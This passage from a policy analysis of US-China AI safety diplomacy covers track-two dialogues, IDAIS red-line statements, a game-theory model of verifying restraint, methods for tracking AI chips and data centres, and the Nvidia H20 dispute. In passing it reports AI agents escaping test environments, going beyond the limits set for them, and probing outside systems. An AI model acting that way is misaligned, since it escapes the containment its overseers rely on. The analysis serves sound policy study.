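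The same problems would arise if a Chinese company's agents broke into an American system. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), Chan told AFP that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" because they already struggle to win trust abroad. In October a group of security researchers with Californian roots detected a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent said the agents came from evaluations of other developers' models and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting. This incident was far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but again outsiders found the agents before the company had said anything publicly.

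### The gap between expertise and authority

It isn't clear who would share all this, even if both governments wanted to. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the people who know most about testing AI models mostly lack the power to act on what they find, and the people with power lack the staff to evaluate the models themselves. Asia Society argues that when leaders endorse talks under these conditions, they get "a channel rather than a process".

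In Washington, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has the experts but no power over releases. Bessent has Trump's authority to run the talks, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little experience with AI. The National Security Agency has technical skill and political influence, but Chinese officials would have good reason to be guarded with an American intelligence agency. The White House cyber office also wants to lead on frontier AI, though it specialises in defending networks. Trump replaced its director in November after a series of technology outages.

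China's Foreign Ministry represents the country in AI talks but lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that regulate AI. The internet regulator has authority but mostly checks content. The experts, many of them at institutions in the CnAISDA network, have no authority to negotiate.

A more senior Chinese delegate would still need technical advice. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who has influence over the internet regulator through a party commission. Cai could probably get an answer from any ministry, but he would need someone to tell him whether an American account of an escaped model made technical sense.

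Events since Asia Society's analysis are consistent with it. Two senior economic officials discussed an incident channel in New York, and within a week their leaders agreed to create one, but it was still not working in mid-November. However, two months is not long for this kind of work, and a lack of interest would look the same from outside. Bureaucracy will be the better explanation if Trump and Xi assign the channel to particular agencies and it still doesn't work. If they never assign it, the problem is more likely to be political will.

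Asia Society expects progress to take at least one or two years. It suspects that nuclear and biological risks would be easier to discuss than hacking, because Washington accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure. By starting with an incident channel, the governments have taken up hacking first, since most of the incidents it would handle are likely to be intrusions.

### How much the dialogue should attempt

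MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain a regular exchange of methods among technical experts. They would begin with hacking, with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and with failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Under this approach, each country takes the precautions it sees as good for itself, whether or not the other does the same. If China stopped testing whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, the United States would keep testing its own.

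This needs little trust and no verification. It suits precautions that are worth taking even if the other side doesn't take them, such as stopping a model from escaping its test environment. It is much less useful for precautions that would make a company lose its lead, because no government will want to impose those on its own companies while the other side's companies go without them.

Triolo would go further, adding a crisis mechanism and agreed red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, model theft and military escalation by autonomous systems. In July MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed to the beginnings of a crisis mechanism, but without the red lines. A threshold for the incident channel would be easier to accept than a red line, because it would only require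 a government to call when something had gone wrong, while a red line would require it to stop its companies or army from doing certain things.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, has made the most demanding proposal, which would place constraints on both countries. But after the September summit, he told a panel that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement harder.

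The agenda Bessent described in November is closest to MacCarthy and Schonander's. Trump's "joint guardrails" could mean any of the three. For the guardrails to restrict anything, the two governments will have to negotiate, which MacCarthy and Schonander think they should not yet attempt. An exchange of methods could start sooner. Techniques for containing AI agents during tests would be a sensible first subject, because developers in both countries have had agents go outside the limits set for them.

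## Unofficial talks between experts

After the Geneva meeting of May 2024, the American and Chinese governments held no official talks on AI for more than two years. But experts from the two countries kept meeting in track-two dialogues, where they could discuss weapons, accidents and dangerous models without committing their governments to anything.

### How a track-two dialogue works

The participants are usually former officials, retired officers, academics and think-tank researchers. Some dialogues also include people from industry. One of these, held in Beijing, produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). The participants talked off the record for four days and drew up recommendations for their governments.

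Ideas often reach officials through private conversation. At about the time of the Geneva talks, another group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), the American members had met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards. One of them, a former senior official, described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer". He hoped the Chinese members did something similar, but could not be sure.

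In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who takes part in a dialogue run by Brookings, gave two reasons for using people outside government. He said that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" and that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. If an American diplomat proposes that any unauthorised intrusion by an AI agent should count as an incident, China may treat this as the American position and hold Washington to it. A professor can propose the same definition, hear the objections and offer another the next morning.

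Talking off the record also lets people say things that would cause trouble in an official meeting. During an argument about error rates for weapons, a Chinese participant in the series of talks held in Thailand suggested a 75% safety level. When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, he asked whether the loss was "one dead American". He may have been joking, and the talks continued.

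In one role-play exercise from the same series, a weapon belonging to one of two imaginary countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, kills a pilot from the other, and the country that owns it blames the algorithm. The players soon realised that nobody would believe this. The former official thought the exercise had persuaded the Chinese side to go beyond general principles. The group then drafted standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents, including how one country could know that the other had repaired a faulty weapon before using it again. The planned incident channel has the same problem, since each country would need to believe the other's explanations.

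### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The longest-running of these dialogues on AI is probably between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. According to participants in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, and the first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said the organisers feared an arms race in which neither side could explain its intentions to the other. They began with two countries because they thought norms on nuclear weapons had also started between two powers and then spread.

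The Minderoo Foundation, set up by Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, funds the dialogue. The teams have met in third countries, and online during the pandemic. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The teams have discussed how military AI identifies targets, whether it complies with international law and how to reduce risks at each stage of its use.

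The most tangible product of these talks is a set of definitions. The two teams found that they sometimes meant different things by the same term, so each wrote a glossary for the other to read, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains. They did not try to agree on a single text. The Chinese glossary, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), distinguishes "weapons" from "weapons and equipment", which also covers supporting technical equipment. A promise about AI in "weapons" might therefore leave out a system that an American negotiator thought it included.

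The dialogue has moved slowly. At its twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Xiao Qian, who has taken part from the beginning, told the Brookings panel that the dialogue had built understanding and trust among the experts, but tension between the two countries had limited its progress.

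Participants also connect the dialogue with the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American team, said the experts had agreed on this principle and were proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed it, but he did not say that the leaders had got it from them. Forrest traced the agreement to the glossary. This is unlikely, because by Sullivan's account officials had already been negotiating the statement for months when the glossary came out in August 2024.

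The United States had already adopted the principle in 2022, so it did not need the dialogue to come up with it either. It is plausible that the experts helped by making the idea familiar in Beijing, but the evidence for this is the participants' own accounts.

The dialogue might be more useful for questions the Lima statement left open. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests that experts begin discussing whether to extend the principle to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two sides to examine these systems step by step to find where AI is dangerous.

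### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) focus on the dangers of advanced AI itself. Four scientists started them in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua. The dialogues are also open to scientists from other countries, and IDAIS publishes a joint statement after each meeting. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, as has Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the second and third statements.

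| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system may cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, and proof from developers that their systems will stay within the red lines |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | International red lines and research into AI that is safe by design |
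| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to prevent cyber and biological attacks that use AI |

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the signatories' demand that a third of research budgets go to safety. They also wanted governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, signed in Beijing, opposes AI that seeks undue power, deceives its creators, or helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Its first red line forbids AI to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This rule has become harder to apply now that developers use AI to help build its successors. A company could argue that it gave its approval when it started the research programme, even if it did not check each improvement.

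In Venice, the scientists called for developers to be required to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which reprints the statement, adds that countries could require compliance with global standards for access to their markets. The signatories also called for independent research on verification. The Shanghai statement, which Concordia AI summarises in *Special Edition*, again addressed red lines.

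The London meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April, dealt with a more immediate danger. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would acquire some of the hacking abilities of states. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted a "legal compact", not just voluntary promises. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text, which assigns the United States and China a particular responsibility to coordinate.

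The signatories recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, though they conceded that this would only slow the spread of that knowledge. They also wanted companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments to share warnings about AI-enabled hacking.

Neither national government requires such testing. But the London statement is closer to the official agenda than the earlier statements, because both governments say they want to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and terrorists.

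### Which subjects rivals can safely share

American critics of such talks worry that safety research will help China build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) shows that this depends on the area of research. It assesses four areas against four risks: joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or create opportunities for sabotage.

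| Area | Example | What could go wrong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much compute a company used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security | Less risky |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country pushes standards that favour its companies | Less risky |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to build harmful systems | More risky |
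| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | A partner learns how to get more out of its own models | More risky |

Cooperation on testing is risky because good testers try to bring out the most a model can do. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. An equally effective technique developed for a hacking test would help anyone who wanted to make a model better at hacking. A shared definition of an incident would not reveal such techniques.

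Sharing safety technology has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Americans benefited if Soviet weapons were harder to set off without permission, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Bucknall and colleagues based their judgements on reasoning rather than experiments, and did not weigh the benefits of cooperation in each area. Several of them also have a stake in such cooperation: Bengio co-founded IDAIS, and two others work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises it. But their distinctions between areas are useful even to someone who would set stricter limits.

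Even when a subject is safe to discuss, the two sides may not both want to discuss it. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common concerns in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies. Researchers who read both languages went through them line by line, sorted 430 passages by risk and by method of governance, and judged how far the two countries' views overlapped.

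They found strong overlap on making AI reliable and transparent to users, using AI to improve safety, and consulting with companies and outside experts. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It was weak on privacy, liability and disclosing information.

The two countries' documents could differ greatly even on topics where they overlapped moderately. Both countries worried about chemical weapons, for instance, but a Chinese state institute tested for hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. In the American documents, the question was whether AI would make a weapon easier to build than it was with the internet alone. The Chinese documents also contained much less about AI that copies itself or evades human control.

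These findings describe the first half of 2024. Much of the American evidence came from Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked. The team settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how consistently its members sorted the passages, so another team might sort some of them differently.

Together, the two papers suggest that incident reporting is a better place to start than joint testing of dangerous capabilities. Both countries see a need for evaluations, but these could reveal a great deal. Standards for reporting incidents would reveal less, although the two sides would probably have to negotiate what to report because they overlap only weakly on disclosure.

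Later work finds more agreement. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) describes a Strategic Foresight Group study that concluded that the United States, China and several other countries were adopting complementary approaches to the most severe risks. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, finds common ground on testing before release and reporting serious incidents. But it counts state laws and voluntary frameworks as evidence, so the agreement is weaker than it sounds.

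In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) warns that safety experts too often assume China shares their concerns. He writes that Chinese policymakers worry more about political unrest and chatbots that harm children, and that Chinese companies think runaway self-improvement is a long way off. But Xiao has observed that many experts on both sides have similar fears. Both may be right, because the people who attend safety dialogues are not typical of either country's officials.

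### What the talks have influenced

People on both sides say that unofficial talks helped bring about official ones. The former American official who went to Thailand thought that without the unofficial talks, AI would probably not have been on the leaders' agenda at Woodside in 2023, because officials first had to become comfortable with a complicated subject. A Chinese account in China-US Focus calls track-two channels an important foundation for the official dialogue. The unofficial talks did come first, but ChatGPT's release a year before Woodside had also given both leaders an obvious reason to discuss AI.

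Governments can also ignore the advice. In January 2024, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* urged the two governments to focus on a few concrete issues, or risk creating another forum for the "ritual airing of grievances". The Geneva talks four months later came fairly close to being such a forum.

There is better evidence that track-two talks influenced the debate inside China. Carnegie Endowment researchers found that senior Chinese scientists helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for policy by joining international meetings and signing international statements. This contributed to the creation of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. But one of the main examples, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, was an official meeting, so track-two talks were not the only cause.

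The incident channel of September 2026 is harder to trace. The Venice signatories had called for incident reporting two years earlier, and in May 2026 Xiao proposed a way for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, according to Concordia AI. Washington then proposed such a channel, but officials could also have got the idea from news of the July attack on Hugging Face. Such questions are difficult to settle because a government that adopts an idea from a private meeting has little reason to say where it came from.

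### Criticisms and practical limits

Critics say the Chinese participants are not independent. Many work for state universities or institutes and may be unable to contradict their government. But an American who wants to reach Chinese officials has good reason to talk to people those officials listen to. The American teams also include former officials who brief the Pentagon. The lack of independence matters more when someone presents a joint statement as the free opinion of both countries' scientists. Chinese signatures on a call for red lines show that Beijing tolerates the idea, but it may still not act on it.

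The former official in Thailand assumed that someone at every meeting was spying on the Americans. He did not mind, because "we actually want to impart information", and a Chinese intelligence report would deliver it faster. His reasoning works for talks about why weapons need careful testing, but not for talks about how to build a better model.

The complaint that companies are absent from these talks is only partly true. Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers. At the Beijing meeting of IDAIS, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, describes the officials as enthusiastic. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), on priorities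 for safety research, lists participants from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a Chinese state institute that tests models.

But meeting a chief executive for an afternoon is different from working with the engineers who train the models. Those engineers know which tests failed and how an agent escaped, but their employers have commercial reasons to keep this information secret.

The most serious criticism of the talks is that they change nothing. Ryan Hass of Brookings replies that progress is "very jagged", with meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances. His claim is hard to disprove, since an advance could still follow any failure. The record supports a more modest defence. Although the experts could not make the governments resume official talks, they kept up contacts while those talks had stopped and produced definitions and proposals that officials could use when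 they resumed.

Xiao wrote in September 2026 that American and Chinese researchers had fewer and fewer opportunities to meet. Some fear that taking part in talks will make later travel or academic exchanges more difficult, or cause political and regulatory trouble for their employers. Xiao therefore wants safe places to talk, online or in third countries.

Contact has continued. The head of the Safe AI Forum took a delegation to Tsinghua in March 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), and the London meeting followed a month later. But attending is probably riskier for a young engineer who needs a visa for the next conference than for a famous scientist. A neutral venue doesn't remove that risk if officials at home object to the meeting itself. The two governments could easily reduce it by promising not to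 penalise researchers for attending.

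## Whether an agreement could be verified

The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 called for research on verification. Without verification, neither government is likely to accept limits on its AI companies, because it could not tell whether the other was complying. According to the Associated Press, David Sacks thinks the United States cannot check Chinese promises about AI the way it once checked Soviet promises.

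Sacks left his post as Trump's AI czar in May but still co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. He doubts China's intentions as well as America's ability to check them. If Americans paused, the Chinese would "race ahead", he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on monitoring data centres, quotes Vice President JD Vance giving much the same reason for being unsure about a pause. But in May Sacks also said the two countries could find common ground on AI, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*.

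His doubt about checking matters more than his doubt about intentions, because a government that can check needs less trust.

### How checking can replace trust

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to restrain their AI companies or let them race. The table shows how much a government values each outcome. The numbers are invented, but their order is plausible for a government that fears both dangerous AI and falling behind.

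| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival restrains its companies. Let d be the chance that cheating is caught early enough for the other side to start racing too. If it is, both sides get a payoff of 2.

Let p be the probability that a government's rival shows restraint, and d the probability that racing is detected. A government that shows restraint gets 4 if its rival does the same. If the rival races, the government gets 2 if it detects this and 0 if it doesn't. Its average payoff is therefore 4p + 2d(1 − p). A government that races against a restrained rival gets 3 if it escapes detection and 2 if it doesn't, which averages 3 − d. If both race, it gets 2. Its average payoff is therefore p(3 − d) + 2(1 − p). The average payoff from restraint is at least as high as that from racing when p is at least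 (2 − 2d)/(3 − d).

With no checks, a government has to be 67% sure that its rival will restrain itself. With a 50% chance of catching cheating in time, it has to be only 40% sure, and with an 80% chance, only 18%. So a president who expected China to cheat could still sensibly sign an agreement if the United States would catch most cheating early.

The result is less encouraging if winning alone is very attractive. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he might value it above joint restraint. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, restraint is the better choice only when p is at least (2 − 2d)/(1 + d). A government with an even chance of detecting cheating would then need at least 67% confidence in its rival's restraint, and one with an 80% chance would need at least 22%. If d is below one third, even a government certain of its rival's restraint would do better by cheating.

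Among other simplifications, the model treats p as fixed, although the rival makes the same calculation and would be more likely to restrain itself if checks were better. It also assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent government. If false alarms ended a quarter of the agreements that both sides were keeping, then in the version where racing alone is worth 3, a government with an even chance of catching a cheat would need 50% confidence in its rival's restraint instead of 40%.

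The two sides in the model are equal, whereas American companies are ahead of Chinese ones. A warning three months into a secret project might be early enough for a country with a six-month lead, but too late for one that was already behind. The model also leaves out other countries, the secrets that inspectors might learn, and the chance to punish cheating in later dealings. Better checks would not persuade a leader who would rather race than see both sides hold back.

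### Counting chips and finding data centres

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on compute, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. Code and data take up little space, so they are easier to hide.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examines how one government could check another's use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a company's account of its work was true and that the work obeyed the rules. They would also have to rule out undeclared work at known data centres and the existence of large data centres they did not know about. Failure at any of these tasks would undermine the rest.

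In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect finding unknown data centres to be the first task to become unmanageable as limits get stricter. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In one test, an image-classification program recognised every data centre above that size in its sample but none of the smaller ones. Satellites alone are therefore not enough to enforce a strict limit.

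Ownership records cover more chips than satellite images do. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the facilities for only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so intelligence agencies probably know considerably more. The chips it could not trace to a company included about 1.1 million that it attributed to China.

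New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. They would also need access to Chinese production, which is growing. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes new export controls.

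Some verification methods could be in place within about a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten of them for enforcing American export controls and suggests that they could also help to monitor an international agreement. Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare the chips' serial numbers with export records. They can also pick a few chips at random and ask the owner to send them to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This would cause little disruption, since data centres already have to replace faulty chips.

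A cheaper method uses the speed of light to check a chip's location. Advanced chips contain a secret key that lets them prove their identity. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a correct answer after four milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres and cannot be in China. A slow answer proves much less, because network traffic also causes delays.

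Researchers have tried a simple version of the method on H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot track a chip in transit. Neither the method nor a visit is foolproof. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that smugglers had deceived inspectors at a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining several methods, with a visit when a cheaper check finds something odd.

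### Checking what the chips are doing

A chip in the right place could still be training a forbidden model. To let inspectors check for this, the developer could save the code, the data and copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors would choose a few stages at random, rerun the code on the same data, and see whether they got nearly the same result.

Matching records would show that the declared training took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. To rule out other uses, inspectors would have to account for the data centre's total capacity. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips available for 100 days, or a million chip-days. If its declared work needed only 700,000, it would have to explain the other 300,000. The chips may have been idle, which power meters could help confirm.

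Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device that could sit outside the chips. Sensors would measure properties such as power use, and network taps would record samples of the data that chips exchange. Engineers could add some of these devices to existing data centres, but a precise system might need one for nearly every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. The strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

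*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of each chip. The method is meant to work without processors that both sides trust. It would give inspectors raw evidence of what the computers had done, but they would still need other methods to decide whether the work was allowed.

Chips could also keep their own records. A security feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could log what the chip does and sign the log. This would give inspectors the most detailed view, but they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break existing versions, so manufacturers might have to replace many chips with more secure ones.

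None of these methods will be acceptable if inspectors can take a copy of a company's model. One answer is confidential computing, in which a chip lets an agreed program examine encrypted data without revealing it to anyone. Both sides read the program beforehand, and it reports only whether the model passed. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this on a small scale with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. Another option is a small computing centre guarded by both governments, where information can enter freely but only the test result can leave.

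The simplest checks rely on people. Inspectors could interview employees privately, and companies could let staff report violations to the inspectors without fear of punishment. A large project is hard to keep secret because so many people work on it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. These numbers may fall as AI takes over more of the work. An engineer in China also seems unlikely to report a project that the state wanted to hide. Beijing would have to consent to a formal scheme and let inspectors regularly meet employees in private, which it may be unwilling to do.

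| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use |
| Visits by inspectors | Which chips are at a site | In use for exports |
| Timing a chip's answers | That a chip is near a known server | About a year |
| Staff reports and interviews | Violations that employees know about | Could start with little preparation |
| Rerunning parts of training | Whether training records are accurate | Needs more research |
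| Sensors and network taps | Whether chips did undeclared work | Needs research and mass production |
| Security features in chips | Which code and data a chip used | Needs safer designs and probably new chips |

Several imperfect checks can add up to a good one. If three independent checks each had a 50% chance of detecting cheating, together they would detect it 88% of the time. In the simple game above, with racing alone worth 3, a government would then have to be only 12% sure that its rival would show restraint. Real checks are less independent, since inspectors would need the same government's permission for most of them. The main exception is national intelligence, which the United States and China already collect on each other.

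### The proposal for a full agreement

The most complete plan for a US-China agreement comes from MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the two countries that other states would join. It would ban any training that used more than 10²⁴ operations. Training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller projects would remain unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

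These limits are strict. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 20 times as much compute as the ban would allow. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the limit, and even gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used about five times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Two other plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the ban at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher.

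Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed on 8-bit numbers would take about nine days to reach the monitoring limit and two and a half years to reach the level at which the ban applies. The rule therefore leaves a wide margin of safety, but it would cover many universities and ordinary businesses as well as AI companies.

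Baker and colleagues found that many of the necessary devices do not exist or lack thorough testing. Scher and colleagues nevertheless believe that the agreement would work technically if the two governments adopted it today, because MIRI's plan would begin with inspectors who had permanent physical access to the chips, and would use devices to replace some of the inspectors later. Human inspectors make an early start more feasible, but they also make the plan harder to accept, because Chinese inspectors would need access to American data centres, which Trump seems unlikely to allow.

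The plan's creators acknowledge its other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, the world would lose some useful AI, and inspections might expose secrets. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose that governments build up to it in stages. An agreement has to include China because, by their estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries paused without the rest of the world, they estimate that someone else would catch up in perhaps two years.

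### What checks on compute would miss

A limit on compute becomes weaker as researchers find better ways to train models, because everyone could obey it while models kept improving. If new methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could use 10²⁴ operations to train a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ when the agreement began.

Governments could lower the limit in response, but then they would have to monitor smaller groups of chips and many more owners. Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed limit on compute is likely to work indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defences before the same abilities become widely available.

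MIRI's plan would also restrict research on better training methods. This is much harder to check, because a new idea may begin with a few people and a small experiment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks at ways to check such limits and warns that governments could misuse the same methods. A state that monitors its scientists' work to enforce an AI treaty could easily monitor them for other reasons. Such a system might also be easier to set up in China than in the United States, where researchers would probably challenge it in court.

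Methods designed for thousands of chips also miss most small-scale use. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, but running a few copies does not, and a few copies might be enough for a serious cyberattack. Open-weight models make this worse because inspectors could not track every downloaded copy. An agreement on dangerous models would therefore have to deal with them before their weights became public.

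### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip

In 2025, China's government treated the idea of a chip that can prove its location as a threat, though such a chip might seem a good way to build trust. The dispute concerned the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April and allowed it again in July.

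Between those decisions, two members of Congress, the Republican Bill Huizenga and the Democrat Bill Foster, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have mechanisms for detecting smuggling. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the administration also told officials to explore location features that could show whether chips had reached "countries of concern", as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes.

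China's Ministry of State Security warned on 21 July that foreign chips might contain backdoors, hidden means of access that would let a manufacturer control a device remotely. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and asked it to explain the H20's security risks and provide supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator cited the American calls for tracking and claimed that American experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

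Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors, Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also called built-in backdoors and kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government access and turned out to have serious flaws. Nvidia accepted optional monitoring software as long as the customer controlled it. The company also had a commercial reason to reassure China, where it hoped to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s.

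The Chinese regulator gave no evidence that the H20 could report its location or shut down on command. It also treated the two abilities as one danger, although a chip can report its location without letting anyone shut it down. Industrial policy may also have played a part, since the Ministry of State Security recommended Chinese chips for sensitive work.

But the suspicion had some basis. Four of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches. Washington had also proposed location checks to keep chips away from China but offered China no similar assurance about American chips, so to Beijing the checks looked like surveillance by a rival.

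The idea has since come much closer to becoming American law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has yet to pass that bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the measure, wants a tag on every chip that leaves the United States. The American chip industry's main association calls the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall. The association's members would have to pay for these mechanisms, and its description seems too harsh for location checks, which researchers have already tried.

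The new law might help Washington catch smugglers but make the same technology harder to use in an agreement with China. China would probably accept the technology only if it worked in both countries and could not disable a chip. Engineers from both sides would also need to examine its design. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of any device that can both detect a violation and stop it. Sensors outside the chip might be easier to agree on, because neither side would have to trust the other's chip manufacturers.

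### How far the nuclear comparison goes

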